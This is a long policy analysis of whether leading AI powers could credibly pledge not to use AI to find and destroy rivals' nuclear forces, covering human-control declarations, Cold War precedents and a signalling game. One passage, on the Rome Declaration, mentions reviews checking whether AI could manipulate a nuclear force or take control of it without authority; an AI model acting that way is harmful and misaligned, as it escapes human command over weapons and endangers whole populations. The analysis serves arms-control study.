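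A state can limit how it uses knowledge it cannot give up. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war without restricting chemistry or biology. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not ban satellites or rockets. It contained no verification provisions because American officials thought US intelligence could detect violations. A state with a model that can work out how to hunt submarines still needs sensors in the water, and a model's plan for attacking a command network does no harm until someone carries it out.

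In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed treating AI as an ingredient of other weapons and deliberately making military systems easier to recognize. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" with common standards, such as separate hardware, isolated networks and digital watermarks for military AI. Governments moved missiles into silos to protect them, which also made them easier to distinguish from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could now create such differences on purpose.

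This would be of limited help to a restraint pledge. A watermark could show that a sonar program was military but not which submarines it was tracking. Vaynman and Volpe also say that their scheme depends on secret advantages being small and short-lived, because large or lasting ones would make cheating too tempting. A state that signed a restraint pledge would be accepting a lasting disadvantage.

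The case for limiting conduct and deployment is therefore stronger for some forces than for others. It is fairly strong for submarines in the open ocean, because a navy would have to place many sensors in the water or send vessels to track them. It is also strong for missile defence, which needs interceptors. Entering a command network is at least a definite act, though easy to hide. The case is weakest for mobile launchers, because governments and companies already photograph the ground for other reasons, and better software could search the same images in secret. States that depend on mobile launchers would benefit least from these rules, although AI seems more likely to threaten their forces than to threaten submarines in the open ocean.

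To protect mobile launchers, drafters could try to limit the weapons that would attack them instead of the surveillance that finds them. The United States could promise to keep its nuclear missiles unable to receive new target coordinates in flight. It would then need many warheads for each launcher that drove away after the missiles were fired, however good its software became. The promise would not restrict conventional surveillance, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that a missile contained no receiver. It would also not cover aircraft or conventional missiles attacking from nearby, so it would protect launchers deep inside Russia better than those in North Korea.

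## Why declarations on human control of nuclear launch do not protect others' deterrents

Several governments have made promises about AI and nuclear weapons, and a leading AI power might offer one to reassure a rival. Most of these promises are human-control declarations, which state that humans, not AI, will decide on the declaring state's own use of nuclear weapons. These declarations do not limit what a state does to other states' nuclear forces, as a restraint pledge would.

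### What governments have declared

None of the texts in this table is a treaty.

| Date | Text | What humans should control | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Working paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference | Key decisions about nuclear weapons | United States, Britain, France |
| September 2024 | Seoul "blueprint for action" | Actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
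| November 2024 | Biden–Xi understanding | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States, China |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command and communications systems | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed |
| February 2026 | A Coruña summit declaration | AI-powered weapons in general | 35 states, not including the United States or China |
| July 2026 | Rome Declaration | Nuclear command and launch | Nobel laureates and experts, not governments |

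The declarations vary in scope. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes a British and French policy of keeping humans in control of every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That wording covers steps before the decision itself, such as judging whether a warning of attack is real. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review made a similar commitment about decisions by the president.

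The Seoul blueprint used much the same language. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China did not sign it and that the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Two months later, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording is narrower because it does not mention the AI-generated analysis a leader might base the decision on. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls the Biden-Xi understanding an encouraging precedent but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice.

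Resolution 80/23 demands human control of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a General Assembly committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The final vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

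These votes do not mean that the nuclear-armed states want machines to launch their weapons. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text left out the benefits AI might bring to command systems. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution did not cover risks beyond command systems. Those risks could include AI-aided searches for its launchers, in which case Pakistan's objection came closest to the subject of a restraint pledge.

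The A Coruña declaration, from a summit on military AI in Spain, covers warfare more generally. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that, according to attendees, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The American refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy on nuclear launch.

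More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, attended the assembly in Rome that produced the declaration of 16 July 2026. They called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and for leaders to have more time to decide in a crisis. They also asked states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which check whether AI could manipulate a nuclear force or take control of it without authority.

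*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes an informal meeting in Geneva in June as the first UN gathering on military AI. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India told a UN disarmament debate on 19 October that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. India also offered to turn its policy of not using nuclear weapons first into a legal commitment. That commitment would protect an opponent's deterrent more than a declaration on human control would, because it would forbid a nuclear disarming strike, but it would still permit a conventional one or a cyberattack.

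### How a state could comply and still disarm a rival

Declarations on human control govern how a state decides to fire its own nuclear weapons. AI could make a disarming strike possible by finding the targets, while humans still made every decision to attack them. A state could therefore comply with its declaration and still destroy another state's deterrent.

A state could keep all of these declarations and still use AI to help destroy a rival's deterrent. If the rival relied on 100 mobile launchers, the state could use AI to search radar images, learn the launcher crews' habits and keep a live map of where the launchers were. Once the map showed all 100, analysts would confirm the positions, generals would present a plan, the president would approve it and officers would fire the missiles. The rival could no longer retaliate, even though humans had controlled every decision to use nuclear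 weapons.

Human checks could even make the attack more efficient. In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 100,000 similar trucks, the software flagged 95 launchers and 100 trucks. If analysts rejected all the trucks, the attacker would have 95 targets instead of 195. The checks would also take time, which would help launchers on the move but not one parked under a bridge. If 100 analysts spent two minutes on each image, the review would take about four minutes, and a launcher travelling at 40 km an hour would cover 2.7 km in that time.

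Without using nuclear weapons, the attacker could destroy launchers with conventional missiles or disable command networks with a cyberattack. The Biden–Xi understanding covers neither kind of attack. Even an AI system that selected the launchers and fired conventional missiles at them by itself would be consistent with that understanding. The A Coruña principles would apply to such a system, but neither the United States nor China has accepted them.

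India's 2025 war with Pakistan may show that human control of nuclear launch does not protect other states' deterrents. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons during the war, although he does not name the sites. If he is right, the attack was still compatible with the principle India endorsed at the UN the following year, since India did not use nuclear weapons.

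A cyberattack that cut a rival's leaders off from their nuclear forces could arguably violate resolution 80/23, which demands human control of nuclear command systems without specifying who might take that control away. But the resolution is not binding, and its more specific requests concern the policies that nuclear-armed states adopt for themselves. The fail-safe reviews proposed in Rome would help against the same kind of attack, but they make the state that owns the weapons responsible for protection and place no obligation on the attacker.

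In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, supports an agreement on human control of nuclear launch. He accepts that this is separate from protecting other states' deterrents, and says that states could join the agreement even if they used AI to watch other countries' nuclear forces.

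A state could also keep a restraint pledge while breaking a human-control declaration, so an agreement meant to provide both kinds of protection must include both commitments. For example, a state that connected its own missiles to an automatic trigger would create a serious danger of accidental war without making other states' missiles easier to find.

### What human control does achieve

Declarations on human control can still make nuclear war less likely, which would benefit a forgoing state as much as any other. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, an error that even a perfectly secure deterrent would not have prevented. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. A state that replaced such officers with software, or trained them to trust it too readily, might treat the next false alarm as a real attack.

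The declarations may also lead to more ambitious agreements. Horowitz suggests one on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the two navies shared information to avoid misunderstandings. He thinks the naval agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. The European Leadership Network proposes that states begin by exchanging their policies on human control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. It also proposes a procedure for communicating about AI incidents. Parties to a restraint pledge would need a way to complain that a foreign AI system had entered a nuclear command network, and they could use the same procedure.

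In September 2026, Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient". He pointed out that states had not agreed on definitions or ways to hold one another to account, and that the nuclear-armed states had not held sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. He wants those states to report regularly on how their armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, and he wants independent audits, but neither would reveal much about a separate programme to find another country's submarines.

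A state's agreement to keep nuclear launch under human control is also poor evidence that it would accept a restraint pledge. Leaders generally want to decide for themselves whether to start a nuclear war, and armed forces distrust weapons they cannot fully control. A secure nuclear power therefore gives up little by promising to keep humans in charge, but by accepting a restraint pledge, it would give up a military advantage that might save its cities.

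### Why a threatened state may automate

Promising human control can deprive a state that fears a disarming strike of a way to deter one. An automatic trigger would let it threaten retaliation even if an attack could kill its leaders before they responded. Horowitz warns that states less sure of their second-strike capability may refuse to promise human control for this reason.

Suppose a government believes that an automatic trigger has a 1% chance of firing by mistake over the next ten years. If it sees only a 0.1% chance of a disarming strike in that time, the trigger is the greater danger. But if a rival's progress in AI raises that chance to 5%, and the government thinks the trigger would deter a strike, it may accept the risk of a mistake. The rival would then face a 1% chance of a nuclear attack that nobody had ordered.

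Horowitz suggests that this link between insecure forces and risky automation may help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most sensitive nuclear roles, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, so it may rely more on nuclear weapons early in a war. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation than states with more secure forces.

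The Soviet Perimeter system fits this pattern because it was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack on the leadership. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and received no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. A human might still have fired the missiles, so a modern version could arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi wording, even though a computer would have determined that the country was under attack and that its leaders were dead.

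A state that forgoes frontier AI might be especially prone to dangerous automation. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough about an algorithm to deploy it while it still has serious reliability problems. The forgoing state would have to automate with less capable systems. It might also have fewer people who understood their limits, and research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge of AI tend to trust it too much.

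Horowitz presents this as theory and says it is too early to test. He also gives reasons to doubt it. Armed forces want systems that work, and there is no large set of data on real nuclear attacks for training a warning system. Autocratic leaders may also automate because they distrust their officers, even if their weapons are safe from attack. North Korea is autocratic and its weapons are vulnerable, so if it automated, outsiders would struggle to tell which was the cause.

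A state might also automate nuclear launch to threaten others. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* summarizes their experiment with more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Participants read a scenario in which Russia attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. In one version, humans controlled the decision to strike. In the other, an automated system would respond if NATO intervened.

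When the threat was automated, members of the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to support withdrawing from Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position. If about 50 politicians read each version, a gap of nine percentage points could easily arise by chance. But if automated threats do work, even a state with a secure deterrent might want to make them, or pretend that it could, and a restraint pledge would not remove that motive.

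A US official, Tarun Chhabra, said in 2024 that every country should commit to keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear launch decisions. If Horowitz is right, the United States would make that commitment harder for its rivals to accept by getting better at finding their launchers. Where rivals want automatic launch because they fear a disarming strike, the United States could offer restraint in return for their commitment to human control. But they would have little reason to give up an automatic trigger for a promise they did not believe.

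## Earlier promises not to threaten a rival's deterrent

In 2011 Russia asked the United States for a legally binding promise not to aim its missile defences in Europe at Russian nuclear forces. The United States offered a political statement instead, and the talks failed. This is the closest precedent for a restraint pledge, but similar issues have come up in Cold War proposals to protect missile submarines, an agreement between India and Pakistan, and a dispute between the United States and China. A government may reject such a pledge because nobody could check it, or because it wants to keep the option it would be giving up. Better monitoring can help with the first objection but not the second.

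### Missile defence in Europe

In September 2009 President Obama announced a new plan to defend Europe against small numbers of fairly simple missiles from the Middle East. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official who negotiated with Russia, described it in a speech published in the Atlantic Council's *Trans-Atlantic Missile Defense* (2011). The United States would deploy a radar in Turkey and a warship with interceptors in 2011, then land-based interceptors in Romania in 2015 and Poland in 2018. A more capable system, due around 2020, might also help to defend the United States. Russia feared that later versions of the interceptor would undercut its deterrent.

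NATO leaders and President Medvedev agreed in Lisbon in November 2010 to explore cooperation on missile defence. By the following October, according to a speaker at Brookings (2011), the obstacle was that Russia wanted a legal guarantee and the United States was offering only a political assurance.

Russia also asked for limits on the speed, number and location of the interceptors, the Arms Control Association reported. These limits made sense because an interceptor can catch an intercontinental missile only if it is fast enough and in the right place, and it takes many interceptors to stop many missiles. Russia could have checked the number and location of land-based interceptors with its own satellites. The Belfer Center published a narrower proposal, under which the United States would limit or avoid deploying its more advanced interceptors in places such as the Barents Sea, from which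 they could shoot down Russian missiles.

Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the UN General Assembly in September 2011 that statements about missile defence were not enough and that Russia needed "solid legal guarantees", DefenceTalk reported. He had explained part of the reason in March, when he said that others had told Russia before that something was not directed against it, but Russia had ended up with problems anyway. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Makes New Proposal on Missile Defense* took this as a reference to NATO's expansion.

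Tauscher was willing to put in writing that the system was not directed at Russia, perhaps in a document agreed between Lavrov and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton. She also offered technical information and two joint centres, one to combine radar data and one to plan operations. In a later speech in Moscow, she again invited Russia to observe an interceptor test, according to Inside Defense. But she refused to make any legally binding commitment or accept any limit on missile defences, because they had to keep pace with changing threats. In January 2012 she told reporters that she could not give Russia "assurances that look like limitations", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

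The United States refused because it wanted to remain free to build a better system later, not because the promise would be hard to check. Tauscher said that Russia could confirm the system's limits for itself, that the interceptors would only "chase the tail" of a Russian missile, and that Russia could overwhelm them anyway. If so, the United States would have given up almost nothing by making a promise that covered the existing design.

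Domestic politics also discouraged binding limits. A treaty needs 67 of 100 Senate votes, and the Arms Control Association thought Senate Republicans were unlikely to support one containing the limits Russia wanted. Obama had also promised the Senate in December 2010 that he would support deploying all four phases. The Washington Free Beacon (2012), a conservative outlet, cited unnamed officials as saying that the White House dropped a draft agreement in 2011 because its lawyers found binding restrictions in it. This is weak evidence, but it fits the administration's public position. The United States did accept one binding limit in the New START treaty of 2010, which barred both sides from putting interceptors in launchers for long-range missiles, something the United States had no plans to do.

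Russia's refusal of the political assurance is harder to justify. Some of the projects on offer would have helped it judge the danger, including joint studies of how missile defence might affect its deterrent. But Russia wanted to agree on principles first (The Moscow Times, 2011), and Lavrov ruled out a joint defence network without a binding guarantee. Such a guarantee would also have protected Russia less than he implied, since the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which was binding, in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

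In 1997 NATO declared that it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to deploy nuclear weapons in its new member states. The Moscow Times (2011) carried a proposal to use the same words, as a compromise, about interceptors aimed at Russian missiles. According to the article, the two sides had disagreed about whether the 1997 text was binding, but the United States had kept its promise. This is good evidence that a political promise can last, but weaker evidence that one would survive a strong temptation to break it, since NATO had said it saw no reason to deploy the weapons.

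In November 2011, Medvedev announced that Russia might deploy Iskander missiles and later withdraw from New START, according to Riedy (2011). Odynova (2011) reported that he also threatened to target the European sites. By March 2012, Russian officials were saying that the talks had failed to produce an agreement after a year of effort.

A year later the United States cancelled the fourth phase, citing funding delays and the need for more interceptors in Alaska. This removed the interceptor that most worried Russia, but Russian officials still wanted a binding guarantee. By then the dispute was mostly about what the United States might build next. A state that gave up frontier AI would similarly worry about what a leading AI power might build next, and that power would have the same reason as the United States to avoid a promise that could limit technology it had not yet invented.

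### Sanctuaries for missile submarines

Proposals to protect missile submarines from being hunted date from the early 1970s. In *SSBN Survivability*, a master's thesis, US Navy officer Hayes (1982) assessed five of them for negotiations then under way in Geneva. He asked separately whether each measure could be verified and whether the United States would want it. The table summarizes his answers.

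| Proposal | Could the other side check it? | Would the United States want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Close some waters to submarine hunters | Yes near its own coast, much less so in the open ocean | No, its submarines were already safe and it would lose access to Soviet ones |
| Ban tests of missile warheads designed to explode underwater | Only partly | Yes, if the Soviet Union attached no other conditions |
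| Ban following missile submarines with active sonar | Yes, the crew would hear the pulses | Probably not, it could lead to limits on silent tracking |
| Limit the number of nuclear-powered attack submarines | Yes, shipbuilding is hard to hide | No, it needed them to protect shipping and aircraft carriers |
| Ban large fixed active sonars | Yes, they are big and noisy | Probably not, it could lead to limits on its seabed listening network |

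Hayes thought the United States could easily accept only one of the five measures, and that this one was the hardest to verify. He expected American resistance to the other four, even though they were all at least partly verifiable. The main obstacle therefore cannot have been the difficulty of verification.

In 1972, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed the best-known version of a submarine sanctuary. Under his proposal, each side's missile submarines could patrol large areas closed to the other side's anti-submarine forces and surveillance. The areas would have to be much wider than the range of submarine-hunting equipment but stay clear of shipping lanes. In a conventional war, a submarine on its way to a sanctuary could travel on the surface or tow a buoy that identified it.

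One objection was that an attacker could bombard the whole sanctuary with nuclear weapons. Hayes cites Brian McCue's calculation that doing this to the Sea of Okhotsk, about 1.5 million square km, would take some 15,600 equivalent megatons, a measure of destructive power. The whole American arsenal had about 4,300, so sanctuaries of that size would not have made submarines easy to destroy.

On 16 March 1982, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that both sides withdraw their missile submarines from their extensive patrol areas and agree on limits to where they could sail. This went further than Garwin's plan to keep hunters out, because it would also have confined the missile submarines themselves. The White House replied that this would make American submarines more vulnerable. The objection was reasonable, since the US Navy depended on the open ocean for concealment, while the Soviet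 Union already kept many of its submarines near home. It did not concern verification or reflect a wish to attack Soviet submarines.

Hayes suggested "half a sanctuary" that would avoid this problem. The United States would keep its anti-submarine forces out of the Kara Sea, and perhaps parts of the Seas of Japan or Okhotsk, but its own submarines could go anywhere. In return, the Soviet Union would make a concession elsewhere, such as reducing its land-based missiles. Hayes doubted that it would concede much in exchange for waters it could probably defend already. A restraint pledge has the same structure, but a state that gave up frontier AI would be sacrificing much more.

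The ban on trailing submarines with active sonar had a different weakness. Active sonar reveals its user, which made the ban easy to check but also led the United States to prefer trailing Soviet submarines silently. The ban would have stopped a method the United States hardly used and still allowed the more dangerous one, silent trailing. A restraint pledge limited to conduct that the victim can detect could fail in the same way.

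### An American promise that disappeared

The United States briefly declared something close to a pledge of restraint toward Soviet missile submarines. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, a Center for Naval Analyses study, traces the wording through annual statements to Congress on how weapons programmes affected arms control. In the statement for fiscal year 1980, the Carter administration announced a policy of not developing a capability against these submarines. In the next one, it rejected only a disarming first strike against Soviet nuclear forces, which left room to build that capability and use it in other circumstances. The Reagan administration kept that wording for 1982 and dropped it for 1983.

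In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, wrote that American forces would attack Soviet missile submarines even in a conventional war. He wanted to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour so that escalation would be less attractive to the Soviet Union. Supporters of this strategy also argued that it would tie down Soviet attack submarines and press Moscow to stop fighting (Federation of American Scientists, 1986).

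Admiral Lee Baggett made another argument for the Navy in 1985, telling senators that he did not believe forces in combat could reliably distinguish missile submarines from attack submarines. This difficulty was real and would have made any promise to spare missile submarines hard to keep in wartime. But it does not explain why Watkins listed them among his targets, which he did because the Navy wanted the option of attacking them.

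Perse doubts that the Soviet Union believed the Carter statements, because so many other American officials had implied the opposite. The statements were also reports to Congress, not promises to Moscow, and a new administration could change them without negotiating or giving notice.

Later Soviet proposals also failed. Admiral Carlisle Trost, who succeeded Watkins, rejected Mikhail Gorbachev's call to restrict naval forces in northern waters, saying that it would reduce stability and weaken deterrence in Europe. But according to a Naval Submarine League article that quotes his objection, the American team had itself raised the idea of submarine sanctuaries in unofficial talks.

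Brooks, an American ambassador and former submarine commander, gave the fullest defence of the Navy's position in 1993. He argued that no prudent planner could count on catching even a large fraction of Russia's missile submarines. He also argued that losing them one at a time over days or weeks would give Russian leaders no reason to launch in a hurry, unlike an attack that could destroy all their silos at once. Peacetime patrols near Russia, he added, helped the United States avoid misreading Russian behaviour in a crisis.

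Brooks's argument about time depends on submarines being hard to find. If AI allowed an attacker to locate most of them at the same time, the danger would be much more like the one he described for silos. His article also shows that the United States was not alone in resisting limits on submarine hunting. Soviet negotiators made no serious attempt to obtain them in nine years of strategic arms talks, he wrote, because their deterrent depended mainly on land-based missiles. More recently, the Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018) argues that zones free of submarine hunting would still be useful in the Arctic.

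### Promises not to attack particular objects

India and Pakistan have maintained a much narrower promise for decades. In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, which took effect in January 1991, each promised not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers reactors, fuel and enrichment plants, and other sites with nuclear material. The two governments have exchanged lists of these sites with their coordinates every January since 1992.

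The agreement does not provide for inspections, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Verification mattered less than it would for a restraint pledge, because a state would know if its reactor had been bombed. Neither side had to give up any aircraft, missiles or intelligence, and both had reason to fear radioactive fallout and retaliation.

It would be difficult to extend this approach to a deterrent, because publishing a mobile launcher's coordinates would defeat the purpose of making it mobile, whereas publishing a reactor's gives an opponent little new information. Much also depends on which sites are listed. It is unclear from Kimball's account of the 2025 war whether the nuclear-related sites he says India attacked were on the list.

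In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested that the United States, Russia and China similarly agree not to intrude into one another's nuclear command networks. The agreement would also rule out spying, which a victim could mistake for preparation for a first strike.

None of the three governments has publicly accepted a ban of this kind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications if it could create a risk of nuclear war. They did not promise to refrain from such interference. In 2015 a UN group that included American, Russian and Chinese experts endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public, but this does not clearly cover nuclear command networks.

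In this case both explanations for refusal are plausible. Intruders try to stay hidden, so a government could not be confident that its rivals were complying. Governments also have reasons to keep the option of intruding. The US Missile Defense Review of 2019 said that in a regional conflict or one with a "rogue state", American forces would disrupt or destroy missiles before launch. A promise that protected North Korea's command network would rule out one way of doing that. The United States would give up less by making the promise to Russia and China, though it would still lose intelligence about their forces.

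### Acknowledging mutual vulnerability with China

Chinese experts have long wanted the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country has a second-strike capability against the other. American governments have partly met this request. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review referred to strategic stability with China, and the missile defence reviews of 2019 and 2022 said the United States relied on nuclear deterrence to deal with China's intercontinental missiles. None of these documents accepted vulnerability as permanent or ruled out attacks on Chinese nuclear forces.

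Supporters say the United States would give up little by acknowledging that it and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, because the vulnerability already exists. A State Department advisory board recommended in 2012 that both countries treat it as a fact of life. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that trying to escape it would bring the United States small benefits and worsen relations with China. Opponents fear that acknowledgement would make China feel freer to use conventional force against Taiwan or Japan, and make Japan doubt America's willingness to defend it. Some also want to keep open the option of limiting the damage China could do in a nuclear war.

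Verification is not an issue in this dispute, because acknowledging a fact leaves nothing to inspect. The United States has refused to acknowledge it because of its allies and a desire to keep its options open. China's growing arsenal has weakened the case for refusing by making damage limitation harder.

Acknowledgement would still be worth much less than a restraint pledge, because a government could admit that it was vulnerable today and spend the next 20 years trying to change that. Even the limited assurance about missile defence did not last. Less than three years after the 2022 review, President Trump ordered the defence that became Golden Dome, which is meant to stop China's missiles too.

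## Whether a leading AI power's pledge could be believed

A nuclear-armed rival could have good reason to doubt even a sincere promise of restraint from a leading AI power. American war plans alone would give it reason for doubt. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes damage limitation as a requirement to defeat enemy nuclear forces by destroying them on the ground, intercepting them in the air or disabling them by other means. An attacker trying to defeat a deterrent would use the same three methods.

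### What the leading power would give up

The current US nuclear strategy, from 2024, provides for using long-range weapons to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces, according to Mediafax's *NBC News*, a Romanian summary of the American network's reporting. This may soon change, as NBC reported in August 2026 that a Pentagon review would put less emphasis on damage limitation and more on tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that month that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other, because both have nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) notes that he came close to acknowledging mutual vulnerability, as China has long wanted the United States to do.

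The new strategy's change of emphasis is far from a promise, since Mediafax reports that it would not take any option away from the president. Congress has also paid to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on land-based missiles. Golden Dome, if it worked, would also help the United States limit the damage from Russian and Chinese missiles.

The United States has more to lose from the pledge because of its promises to allies. It threatens to use nuclear weapons in defence of countries such as Japan, but an enemy may doubt that it would risk American cities for them. Supporters of a larger arsenal argue that superiority in long-range weapons makes such threats believable, because an opponent that expects to lose an all-out nuclear war will back down earlier. Colby instead wants limited nuclear options that match the limited American stakes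 in a regional war. If he is right, the United States could defend its allies and still leave China's long-range forces alone. A restraint pledge would weaken those alliances if the supporters of superiority are right, but the Arms Control Association calls their theory as untested as any other approach to nuclear risk.

The United States could keep some counterforce capability, because the pledge covers only AI-enabled means. American missiles can already hit silos without AI, since silos do not move. The United States would lose the chance to use AI against the submarines and mobile launchers that it cannot reliably find today. China's growing arsenal also reduces the value of that chance, since American long-range forces will soon be too small to meet the traditional requirements of damage limitation.

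Much less is publicly known about how China and Russia plan to attack nuclear forces. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, but this policy has the same gaps as India's. The Chinese paper on AI-directed submarine hunts shows some interest in a relevant technique. A Chinese pledge would contradict less published doctrine than an American one, but China's secrecy would give outsiders less evidence to judge it by. Russian practice matters less because Russia would probably receive the pledge, not give it.

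### Why a promise made today may not hold later

The fullest analysis of how a leading power could make such a promise believable is *Demonstrating Restraint*, by the AI policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026). They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They want this mainly for American security, because a frightened rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that advantage. The promise they consider is broader than a restraint pledge because it covers every threat to a state's survival. But it concerns only what the United States would do with its advantage, whereas a restraint pledge would also forbid developing the means of attack.

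In what has been called the power-shift problem, the leading state makes its promise while other states can still punish it, but has to keep it after they have lost much of that power. The threat of trade sanctions might restrain the United States today, but it would matter much less if AI had made the US economy many times larger. A government's good behaviour under today's constraints is also weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

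The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In game theory, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, in this case how much it would want to use its advantage. Standard models treat it as fixed, but governments change hands and leaders change their minds. The Carter administration's policy of not threatening Soviet missile submarines lasted only a few years. If a rival sees a 2% chance each year that a government willing to break the promise will come to power, the chance that this will have happened is 18% after ten years and 33% after twenty.

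### What the game shows about promises and payments

Patell and Guest use a simple game to test whether a state can overcome these problems by sending a costly signal, meaning an action that would harm an insincere state too much to be worth taking. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal of restraint. The fearful state then either starts a preventive war or waits. If it waits, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

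Each side loses *c* in a war. If the leading state uses its advantage, the fearful state loses *V*_B, which is more than *c*. An aggressive leader gains *V*_D from dominance, while a restrained one gains nothing. If the leader does not use its advantage, neither side gains or loses anything except *m*, the loss from signalling. The table shows the four kinds of signal, with examples adapted to a restraint pledge.

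| Signal | When the leader pays | Does keeping the promise avoid the cost? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public treaty whose breach would cost it allies and trade |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A payment to forgoing states when they sign |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Yearly funding for a joint warning centre |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the leader gets the payment back | AI chips that a third country holds as security |

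With tied hands, an aggressive leader gets zero if it keeps its promise and *V*_D − *m* if it breaks it, where *V*_D is the value of dominance and *m* is the penalty for breaking the promise. It therefore keeps its promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*_D. If dominance is worth 50 and the penalty is 30, the leader gains 20 by breaking its promise. If the penalty is 60, it loses 10. Both types of leader would make the promise in that case, so the fearful state learns nothing about which type it faces, but it can safely wait because neither would attack.

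Money that the leader has already spent has no such effect. If an aggressive leader has paid 10, it ends up with 40 if it uses its advantage and −10 if it does not. If it has paid 30, the results are 20 and −30. Using the advantage is better by 50 in both cases.

A very large payment doesn't expose an aggressive state either. If war costs 20, a restrained state will pay up to 20 to avoid it. An aggressive state will pay up to 70, because avoiding war also preserves its chance of gaining 50. Any payment large enough to discourage the aggressive state would therefore also discourage the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs work under the same condition as tied hands.

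This result applies only to spending that leaves the leader's later choices unchanged. Scrapping a network of submarine-hunting sensors would be expensive, but it would also make an attack harder, so it could reasonably reassure a rival. The game also omits much of what the fearful state could do while it waited, such as building decoys or more missiles.

It is hard to say how large the penalty for breaking a promise would be. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments punish promise-breakers mainly by refusing to deal with them later, which might not worry a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a state that could simply outgrow its rivals might not want to rule them as a tyrant. But they doubt that this would be enough by itself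 to make a promise credible.

### How much doubt a fearful state can tolerate

A fearful state can prefer waiting to war without being certain that the promise will hold. If it thinks the leader will turn aggressive with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *p* × *V*_B, where *V*_B is its loss from being overpowered. If it would lose *c* by going to war, waiting is better when *p* is below *c*/*V*_B. For example, if it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being overpowered, it does better to wait when it thinks the risk is below 20%.

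Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to gain one, and whether it would use one to destroy its rivals. If the rival gives each of these a probability of one half, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall risk is 12.5%, and the rival waits even without a promise.

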